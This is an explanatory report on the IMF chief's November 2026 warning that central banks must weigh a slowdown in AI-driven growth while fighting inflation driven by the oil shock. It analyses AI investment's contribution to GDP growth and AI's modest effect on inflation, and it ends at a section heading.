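# Georgieva's November 2026 warning: an AI growth slowdown and central banks' fight against inflation

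## What Georgieva said on 6 November 2026, and the inflation problem behind it

Kristalina Georgieva is the managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), an organisation of nearly all the world's countries that monitors their economies and lends to governments in financial trouble. On 6 November 2026 she said that central banks, the public institutions that set short-term interest rates, would have to take any slowdown in AI-driven growth into account as they fought stubborn inflation. War in the Middle East had closed the Strait of Hormuz that year, the sea route for much of the Persian Gulf's oil, and higher energy costs had pushed up consumer prices around the world. Meanwhile, technology companies were spending heavily on data centres and chips, which helped some economies keep growing through the energy shock.

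### The remarks

Georgieva spoke at the IMF's headquarters in Washington; the press accounts do not name her audience. Her main point was that central banks would have to take any "slowdown in the AI-driven growth impulse" into account when they assess "the necessary steps in the fight against stubborn inflation", according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Says Central Banks Must Weigh an AI Growth Slowdown* (2026), which draws on Reuters. The "AI-driven growth impulse" is her phrase for the extra economic growth that comes from investment in AI and trade in AI equipment. Building a data centre in Texas adds to this growth, as does exporting memory chips from Korea for use in data centres.

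Georgieva said the AI investment boom was sustaining growth in some countries and cushioning the shock to oil supply, but was also adding to inflationary pressure and to concern about financial stability. The concern is that losses in one part of the financial system will spread and cut off credit to firms and households that had nothing to do with them.

*IMF总裁：各国央行需考量AI驱动增长或放缓* (施, 2026), a dispatch for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports her comments on markets. Worries that economies depended too much on the AI investment boom and that asset prices were too high were moving markets worldwide. She expected the swings to continue and to complicate central banks' work at a time when the risks to price stability were growing. She was speaking one day after a steep fall in US share prices. Central banks set interest rates with the economy a year or more ahead in mind, and when share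 prices swing sharply from week to week, it is hard to judge how cheaply firms will be able to raise money by then.

EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Says Market Volatility Complicates Central Banks' Inflation Fight* (2026), published on 9 November, dates Georgieva's comments on volatility, dependence and valuations to 7 November and treats them as a follow-up to what she had said the day before. But Xinhua posted 施's dispatch, which already contained all of those comments, at 11:33 on 7 November in Beijing, when it was 22:33 on 6 November in Washington. The comments therefore date from 6 November.

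Georgieva's key sentence was conditional. The one aim she named was the fight against inflation, and she treated an AI slowdown as something that could change how much action that fight required. She did not predict that AI-driven growth would slow, and in the reported remarks she gave no probability, size or date for a slowdown. IMF staff had modelled a sharp pullback in AI investment the month before, but, as EconoTimes notes, she did not repeat their figures. She also did not recommend a cut in interest rates, and left open how central banks should respond. A central bank that factors in weaker growth might cut rates, skip a planned increase, or do nothing because prices are still rising too fast.

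### What the IMF's advice can do

The Nation's *Road to Bangkok 2026* (2026), a Thai newspaper's guide to the IMF, compares the organisation to a family doctor. The IMF has 191 member countries. It examines each member's economy once a year and advises on policy, lends to countries in financial crisis, and trains officials. Governments that borrow from it accept conditions, which can include conditions on monetary policy. Its advice isn't binding on other members. The US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England set interest rates through their own committees under their own laws, and the IMF's managing director has no vote on any of those committees.

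Georgieva does have an audience. Finance ministers and central bank governors come to the IMF's meetings every spring and autumn, and the IMF's forecasts are a common reference point for their discussions. The main one is the *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF staff's twice-yearly global forecast. Even that has limited formal standing. The October edition (2026) carries a disclaimer that the views in it are those of the staff and do not necessarily represent those of the Executive Directors, who sit on the board for the member countries, or of their national authorities. A few sentences from the managing director about central banks in general have even less formal weight, and matter as an argument that central bankers can accept or reject.

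### Interest rates, inflation and two kinds of shock

A central bank steers inflation mainly by setting the policy rate, a short-term interest rate. If the Bank of England raises its policy rate by a quarter of a percentage point, for instance, lenders soon charge more for new mortgages, and borrowers have less to spend on other things. Weaker spending then slows the rise in prices, usually after many months.

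Headline inflation is the yearly rise in consumer prices, including food and energy. If a household's usual shopping cost $100 a year ago and costs $104.70 now, headline inflation is 4.7%. Core inflation leaves out food and energy. A jump in petrol prices raises headline inflation at once, but core inflation rises only when, say, a bus company raises fares to cover its fuel bill. Central bankers watch core inflation closely because food and energy prices swing a lot, and because it gives them some idea of how far an energy shock has spread to other prices.

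Worldwide headline inflation rose in August 2026 as energy prices rebounded after a short ceasefire in the Middle East, while core inflation stayed moderate, according to *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai about the IMF's October forecasts. Core inflation did rise in the United States, mainly because the prices of travel services recovered, and in some advanced economies the soaring cost of memory chips had begun to raise the prices of core goods.

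Economists also sort the causes of inflation by what happens to output. A demand shock is an unexpected change in spending, which moves output and prices in the same direction. For example, if technology companies suddenly order twice as many servers, manufacturers produce more and charge more for each. A supply shock is an unexpected change in the cost or capacity of production, which moves output and prices in opposite directions. When tankers cannot leave the Gulf, refineries make less petrol and drivers pay more for it.

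The difference matters a lot to a central bank because the policy rate works on spending. When demand is too high, a higher rate brings both output and prices back down to where the central bank wants them. But a higher rate cannot increase the supply of oil from the Gulf, so it can slow the price rises caused by a supply shock only by further weakening an economy that the shock has already weakened.

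In 2026 central banks faced two shocks at once. IMF staff classed the war as a negative supply shock and the surge in AI investment as a positive demand shock. The war lowered output and the AI boom raised it, so their effects on growth partly cancelled out, but both pushed prices up. Georgieva could therefore consistently call AI investment both a cushion and a source of inflation in the same remarks. By the same reasoning, if the AI boom faded, output would lose that support and one of the upward pressures on prices would go, but the oil shock would remain. IMF staff left open whether AI will in time also become a positive supply shock by making workers and firms more productive.

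### The war and the price of oil

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by shutting the Strait of Hormuz. A fifth of the world's crude oil and natural gas passes through the strait, according to Investment Executive's *IMF expects world economy to grow a sluggish 3% this year* (2026). Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) says the strait carried about a quarter of seaborne oil trade before the war. The two figures are compatible because the second counts only oil shipped by sea.

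Before the Iran war, the IMF had been about to raise its estimate of global growth because of a boom in technology investment, calmer trade relations and buoyant financial markets, according to Axios' *Iran war "halted" global economic momentum and fueled inflation, IMF warns* (2026). In April it instead cut its 2026 growth forecast to 3.1% and raised its inflation forecast to 4.4%. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the IMF's chief economist, warned of a major energy crisis if the fighting continued.

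The disruption hurt growth less than its size would suggest. IMF staff estimated in October that the closure alone would have taken 0.9 percentage points off global growth in 2026, but that various adjustments had reduced the loss to about 0.3 points. Gulf producers rerouted some of their output, producers elsewhere pumped more, and companies and governments ran down their stocks. The world economy also uses less oil for each dollar of output than it once did. The AI boom helped too, by adding to demand. The World Bank's *The global economy has been resilient — so far* lists strong AI-related investment among the reasons for the resilience, together with quick government support and better economic policy in many developing countries.

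Some of this protection is limited because stocks run out, and IMF staff warned that they were approaching levels at which prices could jump sharply. In August, Georgieva had similarly said that oil and gas stockpiles were shrinking before "a very long winter in the Northern Hemisphere", as Song (2026) reported for the South Korean outlet Financial News.

In its October forecasts, the IMF assumed that oil would average $95.74 a barrel in 2026 and $87.39 in 2027. The 2026 figure is about 41% above the 2025 average, which implies a 2025 price of roughly $68. Even in 2027, then, oil would cost over a quarter more than before the war. This assumption was fairly hopeful, because the IMF's baseline, its central forecast, has the strait reopening in March 2027, four months after Georgieva spoke, and conditions broadly back to normal by October of that year.

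### The October 2026 forecasts

IMF staff expected headline inflation worldwide to rise from 4.1% in 2025 to 4.7% in 2026, then fall back to 4.1% in 2027. These rates are well above the richest countries' inflation targets, partly because the world average includes many economies where prices usually rise faster. Changes between forecasts better explain why Georgieva called inflation stubborn. Some of the earlier figures below are calculated from the revisions that Xinhua and 后 report.

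| IMF forecast (%) | Global growth, 2026 | Global growth, 2027 | Headline inflation, 2026 | Headline inflation, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| July 2026 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| October 2026 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 4.1 |

The growth forecasts hardly moved, but the inflation forecast for 2027 rose each time, by a total of 0.4 percentage points in six months. In April the staff expected the energy shock to pass quickly enough for inflation to be lower in 2027 than in 2025, but by October they no longer did. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) had already concluded that the gradual fall in global inflation over the previous years had stalled, and urged policymakers to preserve price stability.

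The October forecasts had core inflation returning to 2%, the big central banks' target, at the end of 2027 in Japan and Britain and only in the middle of 2028 in the euro area and the United States. On that path, the Federal Reserve still faced more than a year and a half of above-target core inflation when Georgieva spoke, and any slowdown in AI investment during that time would come while it was still trying to bring inflation down.

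The baseline put global growth at 3.5% in 2025, 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, but growth was unusually uneven across countries. Only 32 economies accounted for 95% of it, against 54 in the April forecast, and the staff had lowered their forecasts for about 47% of economies. The countries that did best needed little imported energy, sold a lot of AI hardware, or both. South Korea imports its oil, but foreign demand for its semiconductors was expected to lift growth to 3.3% in 2026. The United States, a net energy exporter with heavy technology investment, was forecast to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027. The forecast for the euro area was 1.1% and then 1.2%, and for Japan 0.7% in 2026. Saudi Arabia's economy was expected to shrink by 3.3%, and those of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar by more than a tenth.

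Georgieva said AI investment was sustaining growth in *some* countries, but the central bank of a poor, oil-importing country with no chip industry faced the inflation with very little of that support. An AI slowdown would do less direct harm to such an economy, though it could still hurt it through falling markets and more expensive credit. For the Federal Reserve or the Bank of Korea, the same slowdown would remove one of the main supports of growth.

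The oil shock and the AI boom are also linked. IMF staff warned in October that limits on energy could weaken the momentum from AI, which depends on data centres that use a lot of electricity. In that case, the slowdown Georgieva described would coincide with another rise in energy prices, and central banks would face weaker growth without any obvious relief from inflation.

### How her message changed over a year

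Inflation was the lesser worry in October 2025. Georgieva (2025), in *Opportunity in a Time of Change*, judged the world economy to be "better than feared, but worse than we need", and the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2025) from the following week describes inflation as trending down overall, with differences between regions. In February 2026 she spoke of AI mainly as a promise. The Pioneer's *AI could lift global growth by 0.8%, says IMF Chief* reports her saying that it could add 0.8 percentage points to global growth, with job losses and financial instability as the risks. By April the war had become the main concern. Her speech before that month's meetings, as the IMF (2026) summarised it, was about how to weather the new shock, while her staff were already warning in the April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) that lower expectations of AI profits could reduce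 investment and set off an abrupt fall in markets. By August, according to Song's report, she was also using AI to explain current demand. She said the boom was raising corporate profits and consumer demand in the United States, and that other countries were benefiting by exporting hardware, but that if oil rose again, central banks might have no choice but to raise interest rates, which would slow growth. Early in October, with debt close to 100% of world output, she called for immediate action against price pressures that could worsen over the winter, according to El Plural's *Energía, deuda e inteligencia artificial* (2026). When the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok closed on 17 October, she described their mood as a mixture of "optimism" and "concern", and La Jornada San Luis' *FMI advierte riesgos por inflación, deuda y dependencia de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that she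 named the promise of AI as one source of the optimism. Less than three weeks later she told central banks to be ready for AI growth to slow while they were still fighting inflation.

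## How spending on AI raises economic growth

### From a data-centre order to GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a given period. Statisticians usually calculate it by adding up spending by households, businesses and government, then adding exports and subtracting imports. They subtract imports because the spending totals include foreign goods. When a family in Ohio buys a Korean television, US consumer spending and US imports rise by the same amount (leaving aside the shop's margin), and US GDP does not change.

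The same arithmetic applies to a data centre. Suppose a hyperscaler, one of the few technology companies that build and run the largest data centres, spends $10 billion on a new site in Texas. It pays $2.5 billion to local builders, $1 billion to American makers of transformers and cooling equipment, and $500 million to its own engineers for software, which the national accounts treat as investment. The other $6 billion goes on servers from abroad, with processors from Taiwan, memory from South Korea and final assembly in Mexico. (This split is invented for simplicity.) US business investment rises by $10 billion and imports rise by $6 billion, so US GDP rises by $4 billion. The remaining $6 billion adds to GDP in the countries that made the hardware, in proportion to the value each added.

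To get from spending to growth, economists use a simple formula:

contribution to growth = share of GDP × growth rate × (1 − imported share of the increase)

A category of spending worth 4% of GDP that grows by 25% in a year adds 1.0 percentage point to GDP growth before subtracting imports, which economists call the gross contribution. If 60% of the increase comes from abroad, the net contribution is only 0.4 points.

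Growth depends on the change in spending, not on its level. If the spending in the example stopped growing, companies would still put 4% of GDP into data centres every year, but the contribution to growth would be zero. If it grew by 10% instead of 25%, the gross contribution would be 0.4 percentage points. The "AI-driven growth impulse" in Georgieva's warning can therefore fade while AI investment is still reaching record levels.

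Imports also reduce how much a fall in AI spending hurts US growth. If spending in the example dropped by 25%, the United States would directly lose 0.4 percentage points of growth, and foreign suppliers would lose sales worth another 0.6% of US GDP.

### US growth up to the third quarter of 2026

The US economy grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the government's Bureau of Economic Analysis. An annualised rate is how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year; output rose by about 1.1% in the quarter itself. The bureau's first estimate, in late October, was 3.4%. A separate measure that adds up incomes instead of spending grew by 4.4%, which makes it less likely that the upward revision was a quirk of the spending data.

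Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to stronger business investment in AI and software, and to consumer spending. The first estimate already showed business investment growing at an annualised 12.7%, with information processing equipment, which includes servers, up 37.4%. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reported that software rose 9.6% and research and development 7.5%. Business investment grew at its fastest rate since 2020, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*.

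AI spending probably displaced some other investment, which offset part of its contribution to growth. Housing investment fell by 3.3%. Rainey blames data centres for squeezing out home building, whereas the economist Dean Baker mainly blames mortgage rates, which had risen by more than a percentage point in a year. But Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) also describes businesses that could not find construction workers. Investment in structures other than data centres had been falling since the start of 2025, and real spending on other types of equipment had barely grown in two years.

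Consumer spending also added to growth. It makes up roughly two-thirds of US GDP and rose at a 3.8% rate in the first estimate, so by the formula above it contributed about 2.5 points, before subtracting imported consumer goods. AI may have caused some of that increase, since Baker thinks richer households were spending gains from their shares.

### Why estimates of AI's contribution differ so much

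In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) put AI's share of US growth at about one-third. The asset manager Apollo put it at 65% in November. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI investment was adding only about 0.1 percentage points to US growth. Most of the gap between these estimates comes from how each source treats imports.

The national accounts have no line for AI, so economists must choose categories to stand in for it. In a July paper, Federal Reserve Board economists Paul Soto, Mason Thieu and Jeffrey Allen named this as one of the two main obstacles to a precise figure. The other was the high import content of the equipment, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The economists' own estimate covers software, data centres and power infrastructure. Rubinton and Patro's (2026) study for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis,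 *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, covers information processing equipment, software, research and development, and data centres. Categories this broad also include spending that has little to do with AI, such as a hospital's new payroll software.

Rubinton and Patro's categories added 0.97 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters of 2025, before subtracting imports. The comparable IT categories added 0.81 points in 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom. Peerlabs' *Signal Briefing / SB-2026-009* (2026) quotes both figures. The highest estimate for 2026 is in Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, which found that AI investment, led by software and computers, added about 1.3 points over three quarters in which the economy grew by roughly 2% in total. That calculation predates the November revision and appears not to subtract imports.

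In *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), on the blog Econbrowser, the economist Menzie Chinn used revised third-quarter data to subtract the contribution of imported computers, peripherals and semiconductors from that of computer and software investment. The two were about equal, so the net contribution to growth was close to zero.

Goldman's economists reached a similar result by August. They put AI investment in 2026 at nearly $600 billion, or 2% of US GDP, but estimated that it added only about 0.1 percentage points to US GDP growth (中金在线, *高盛研报：AI总投资近6000亿美元，拉动美国GDP约0.1个百分点*, 2026). The contribution was small because most of the money went to foreign suppliers of chips and servers, according to 方 (*高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩*, 2026). Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026) covers Goldman's November forecast for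 2027.

| Estimate | Period | AI's contribution to US growth | Imports subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinton and Patro | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.97 points | No |
| Apollo | First three quarters of 2026, cumulative | 1.3 points | Apparently not |
| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Close to zero | Yes |
| Goldman Sachs, from 中金在线 | 2026 | About 0.1 points | Yes |
| Goldman Sachs, from Reuters | 2027 forecast | 0.2 points, or 0.6 with semiconductors | Yes |

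Analysts at the firm Euler calculated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off annualised US growth in the third quarter, according to Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026). Apollo's gross figure of 1.3 points over three quarters is about 1.7 points at an annual rate. The periods and categories differ, but subtracting about 1.5 points from about 1.7 would leave a very small net contribution, as in Chinn's calculation.

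Imports bought for AI investment are added to GDP as investment and subtracted as imports, so these purchases have no effect on US output. Kommersant considers only the subtraction when it mistakenly concludes from Euler's figure that AI investment was holding back US growth.

The net figures have problems too, and are probably too low. Chinn's comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is the part of the boom that employs the most American labour. It could also miss chips that companies have imported but not yet installed, which GDP counts as inventories rather than equipment investment. If companies were stocking up in the third quarter, Chinn's method would subtract the imports without adding the matching inventories.

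Goldman also thinks official statistics undercount investment in semiconductors. If a processor is recorded as an import but not as investment, measured GDP is too low. Goldman therefore gives two figures for AI investment's contribution to growth in 2027, 0.6 percentage points with semiconductors counted and 0.2 without them.

Even on the higher figure, most of the money goes abroad. Goldman expects annualised US spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to rise from over $900 billion at the end of 2026 to $1.4 trillion, or nearly 4% of GDP, at the end of 2027. The increase of about $500 billion equals roughly 1.4% of GDP, and less than half of that adds to growth. The comparison is rough because some of the extra spending will reflect higher prices.

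Trade in services hardly changes AI's contribution to growth. Foreign customers' payments to American companies for AI subscriptions count as exports of computer services. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, puts these exports at about $22 billion a year and imports of the same services at $19 billion, though both totals include a lot of ordinary IT work.

None of these figures measures what would have happened without the boom. Workers who build data centres might have built flats instead, which would make AI's true effect smaller than its measured contribution. But electricians and engineers also spend their wages in local shops, which adds output that the formula does not count. Chinn expects this effect to be small for computers but larger for construction.

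The net figure is the better guide to what the United States would lose directly if AI investment levelled off, and most accounts put it at a few tenths of a percentage point. The gross figure is closer to the demand that American AI spending creates worldwide, a large part of which goes to a handful of exporters in Asia.

### Where the rest of the money goes

South Korea's economy grew at an annualised rate of 7.5% in the first quarter of 2026, compared with the 1.8% the IMF had expected. Rapid growth in chip exports outweighed the damage from the war. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reports that the four economies the IMF identifies as the top exporters of AI hardware, South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, beat its forecasts for that quarter by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points.

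Taiwan makes the most advanced processors, and South Korea makes most of the memory. Malaysia packages and tests chips, and Thailand makes disk drives and other components. Mexico, which is not among the IMF's four, assembles servers for American buyers. The exporters also buy materials and parts from neighbouring countries, so some of the income goes to those countries too.

By September South Korea's exports were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were up by a fifth, according to 凤凰网's *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026), a Chinese article based on Wall Street Journal reporting. The same article describes household consumption and other sources of growth in Asia as weak. An economy in that position has little other growth to rely on if export orders drop.

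The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment, according to the October forecasts reported in AP's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). If a few American companies cut their AI budgets, South Korea and Taiwan would lose orders within months.

This helps to explain why only 32 economies account for 95% of global growth, down from 54 in April. Roughly 160 others produce the remaining 5%. IMF staff also attribute the drop to the war, and the recessions in the Gulf would have concentrated growth in fewer economies even if no new data centres had been built.

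### How large the build-out could become

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist who studies how companies finance data centres, estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032. That averages about 3.6% of GDP a year, more than the country spent on its railways, power grid or the internet at comparable stages, according to 凤凰网.

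Apollo's economists give a lower figure than Van Nieuwerburgh. Slok, van Steenis and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* that the AI build-out amounts to 1.9% of GDP a year, compared with 2.3% for the railways and 1.1% for telecoms and fibre. They count only hyperscalers' capital spending and average it over 2022 to 2029, which includes several years before the boom reached its present size. Van Nieuwerburgh also counts related infrastructure and starts later.

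Van Nieuwerburgh's average is about $1.4 trillion a year, the rate Goldman expects by the end of 2027. If both are right, spending would reach its long-run average within about a year and could then stay there until 2032. AI would still be an enormous industry, but investment in it would add little to growth after 2027. Any further contribution would have to come from people using the computers.

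### Growth from using AI

Building a data centre raises GDP during construction. Using it raises GDP only if people and firms produce more with the same effort, for instance if an insurer's staff can settle twice as many claims in a day. Such gains would outlast the construction boom because they raise potential output, the amount an economy can produce without pushing up inflation.

Investment data provide strong evidence of growth from building AI, but evidence of growth from using it was much thinner in late 2026. Output per hour had jumped in some recent quarters, but the data are erratic, and some officials thought the gains came too early for AI to have caused them. They pointed instead to changes from the pandemic, such as mobile ordering, according to Reuters' *US growth boosted by AI, but no sign of a turning point* (2026). Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, who is optimistic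 about AI, accepted that the timing of the gains was still uncertain. Baker expected productivity growth of slightly over 2% in the third quarter, before GDP was revised up, and noted that this was well below the pace of the 1990s technology boom.

Labour productivity can rise because workers have more equipment. Total factor productivity is meant to exclude that effect by measuring how much an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. Apollo's *No Signs of AI in the Productivity Data* found no sign of AI in this measure. Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* also found no financial gain from AI for American companies outside technology.

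These are weak grounds for concluding that the gains will not come. In August 2025, 55% of Americans and 37% of workers already used generative AI tools, according to Rubinton and Patro. But firms usually need years to reorganise around a new technology, and a gain in a few occupations is hard to see in data for a whole economy.

Economists disagree about how large AI's productivity gains will eventually be. According to a Richmond Fed survey of the debate, Daron Acemoglu of MIT argued in 2024 that the tasks AI could do made very large gains unlikely, while Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford expects massive ones. Acemoglu based his argument on what AI models were then meant to do, and they have improved a great deal since. In January 2026, IMF staff treated productivity gains as a possible upside. The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) estimates that AI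 would raise US and global output by 0.3% that year if it started to deliver those gains.

Official forecasters had not assumed that AI would sharply raise trend growth. Most economists put the trend growth rate of the US economy at around 2%, and the Congressional Budget Office, which advises US lawmakers, expected it to fall to about 1.8% as population growth slowed. If they are right, growth of 4.3% depends heavily on demand that can fall.

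### Whether spending had slowed by early December 2026

Company plans pointed to more spending. In October analysts expected Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to invest a combined $892 billion in 2026 and $1,131 billion in 2027, according to Slok and colleagues. These are worldwide budgets, and not all of the money goes on AI. In September 2025 the same forecasts had been $465 billion and $495 billion, which implied growth of only about 6% in 2027. Analysts now expected 27%, from a base nearly twice as high. The earlier forecast proved far too low, which is a reason to be cautious about predicting a slowdown.

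Goldman's November outlook was even more optimistic. EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026) reports that the bank put global AI investment at $1.1 trillion in 2026 and $1.8 trillion in 2027. Goldman saw only a limited risk from the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, which had raised fears of tighter rules on data centres. It expected US business investment to grow by 8% in 2027, compared with a consensus forecast of 4.2%.

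Goldman also expected the boost to growth to fade before spending did. *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that its economists held this view of the US economy in October. Goldman's November outlook puts the largest yearly rise in AI investment, relative to GDP, in the first half of 2027, after which investment keeps growing but adds less to growth each quarter. IMF staff likewise assumed in their October baseline that the boom in AI demand would moderate. The forecasts central banks were using therefore already included some of the slowdown that Georgieva told them to consider, and the danger was a sharper slowdown than forecast.

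Trade data showed no sign of weaker chip sales, most clearly in South Korea's September exports. Combined US imports of computers and semiconductors were higher in the revised third-quarter figures than in the first estimate. The US goods deficit widened from $135.1 billion in September to $149.5 billion in October, and imports of capital goods, which include servers, rose again. Apollo's *Strong Growth, Rising Prices and a Fed Behind the Curve* notes that the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's running estimate of fourth-quarter growth was 3.5% in mid-November.

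Companies may have made some of these purchases early to avoid a 15% US tariff on products made from polysilicon, the raw material for chip wafers. The tariff was due to take effect on 4 December, and Kommersant links the surge in third-quarter equipment imports to that date. If companies did buy early, imports would drop in the following months even if no one had cut a data-centre budget.

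## Whether AI raises or lowers inflation

Georgieva said the AI boom was adding to inflation. To check this, look at what AI makes more expensive and how much of it consumers buy:

contribution to inflation = share of consumer spending × price increase

If households spend 2% of their budgets on a product and its price rises by 10%, headline inflation goes up by 0.2 percentage points. The results below are rough because they use approximate spending shares for the US consumer price index. They also leave out indirect effects, such as a hotel charging more for rooms because its electricity bill has gone up.

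### Memory chips and consumer electronics

AI servers need a lot of memory, and a new memory factory takes years to build. When data-centre operators order more than the factories can make, phone and laptop makers have to pay more for what is left. For example, if the memory in a $600 phone goes from $50 to $100 and the manufacturer passes on the whole increase, the phone's price rises by about 8%, to $650.

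US computer prices rose by nearly 10% in the year to September 2026 and by another 0.5% in October, according to AP's *Inflation runs hotter than expected* (2026). Before 2026 they had fallen for years as chips improved. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026) covers the three months to October, in which prices rose about 5.7% before annualising. If AP's monthly figure refers to the same index, nearly all of that rise came in August and September, and those two months would also account for about half of the increase over the year to September. Prices rose much less in October, but one month is too little to show that the surge was over.

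Computers make up about 0.3% of the consumer basket, so a 10% rise in their prices adds 0.03 percentage points to inflation. Computers, phones and related equipment together make up less than 1%, so even a 25% rise in all their prices over a full year would have added only about 0.2 points.

These figures slightly understate AI's effect because computers would have become cheaper without the boom, and because cars and washing machines also contain chips. If computer prices would have fallen by 5%, AI's contribution through computers is 0.05 points instead of 0.03.

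Electronics matter more for core inflation, which leaves out about a fifth of the basket, so the upper estimate of their contribution rises from 0.2 to 0.25 points. Riccardo Trezzi, a former Federal Reserve economist quoted by AP, put core inflation at 2.8% in October. Even on the upper estimate, electronics would explain less than a tenth of that.

The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* noted the effect of memory chip costs on core goods prices, but attributed most of the rise in global headline inflation in 2026 to energy and food.

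### Electricity

US electricity prices rose by 0.9% in October, the most since April. Households spend about 2.5% of their budgets on electricity, so this added roughly 0.02 percentage points to that month's inflation of 0.4%. AI caused only part of the increase, since electricity prices also depend on the costs of fuel and maintaining the grid.

Philip Lane, a member of the Executive Board of the European Central Bank (ECB), cites two estimates of AI's own effect on energy prices in *AI and monetary policy* (2026). Bogmans and colleagues at the IMF simulated scenarios in which AI could raise US electricity prices by 8.6% by 2030. Spread over five years, that would add about 0.04 percentage points a year to inflation. Two ECB economists considered the extreme case in which gas-fired power stations supply all the electricity for AI data centres. Gas prices could then rise by around 9% in Europe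 and Asia and 7% in the United States by 2026, with AI data centres responsible for about 2 percentage points of the increase.

Both studies date from 2025, and their estimates may be too low given how much hyperscalers have since raised their budgets. In the speech *AI is knocking*, Bank of Canada deputy governor Alexopoulos (2026) notes that data centres were growing too fast for new generating capacity to keep up. But even if AI's effect on electricity prices were twice the IMF economists' estimate, it would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to US inflation.

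The political effect was larger. In November's midterm elections, voters elected dozens of candidates who had promised to slow data centre construction. The World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026) also forecast that data centres would meet local opposition and raise utility bills. Bills can rise steeply near data centres even if the national average does not.

### Construction labour and materials

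Data centres compete with other building projects for electricians, copper and transformers. Several Fed policymakers said AI was pushing up some prices, including copper's, though Rugaber gives no figure for the effect on consumers.

Households do not buy data centres, so the consumer price index does not include them, and their direct contribution to inflation in 2026 was close to zero. Higher building costs reach consumers slowly and indirectly. If an electrician charges more because a data centre has offered her work, a developer may cancel a block of flats, and tenants in that city may pay higher rents a few years later. The fall in US housing investment fits this account, but higher mortgage rates could also explain it, so the indirect contribution is unknown. In *A fragmenting world and an investment mega-cycle*, published in July 2026, Swiss Re expects competition for resources to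 add to inflation in the medium term.

### Spending out of higher incomes

The boom also raises incomes. Engineers in Korean chip factories earn bonuses, American electricians work overtime, and people who own technology shares feel richer. They spend some of the money on things unrelated to AI, such as restaurant meals and flights. The IMF (2025) observed that gains on AI shares were sustaining consumption.

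Price data for individual products cannot identify this channel because the spending is spread so widely. Economists use the output gap, which is actual output minus potential output, as a percentage of potential output. A simple version of the relationship, known as the Phillips curve, is:

inflation = expected inflation + k × output gap + effect of supply shocks

k measures how strongly prices respond when demand runs ahead of capacity. If AI raises US demand by 0.5% of GDP more than it raises potential output, and k is 0.2, inflation rises by 0.1 percentage points. The 0.5% and 0.2 are assumptions, and k is probably larger when workers are scarce.

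| Channel | Price change or assumption | Share of US consumer spending | Effect on yearly US inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Nearly 10% in the year to September 2026 | About 0.3% | 0.03 points |
| All computers, phones and related equipment | 25%, as an upper estimate | Under 1% | Up to 0.2 points |
| Electricity, AI's part only | 8.6% by 2030 | About 2.5% | 0.04 points |
| Construction | No estimate | None directly | Close to zero so far |
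| Spending out of higher incomes | Output gap 0.5% of GDP higher | Spread widely | 0.1 points |
| Petrol, for comparison | 37% in the year to October 2026 | About 3% | 1.1 points |

AI's effects through electronics, electricity and extra spending add up to about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points of inflation. Trezzi estimated that headline inflation was 4% in October, so AI accounts for perhaps a twentieth of it, while petrol alone accounts for more than a quarter.

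Georgieva was therefore right about the direction, but the effect in the United States was small. If the AI boom ended, American consumers would still face most of the inflation they faced in late 2026. Trezzi called that inflation broad and persistent, and the October data support this. Prices rose for beef, restaurant meals and air travel, none of which depends much on data centres.

Most economists polled in February 2026, before the Iran war, also expected a small effect. About a quarter expected AI to raise annual inflation by up to 0.5 points, and 4% expected a larger increase, according to GlobeSt (2026). Another 13% expected it to lower inflation by more than 0.2 points. The remaining respondents, nearly three-fifths, expected little change.

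### How productivity gains lower inflation

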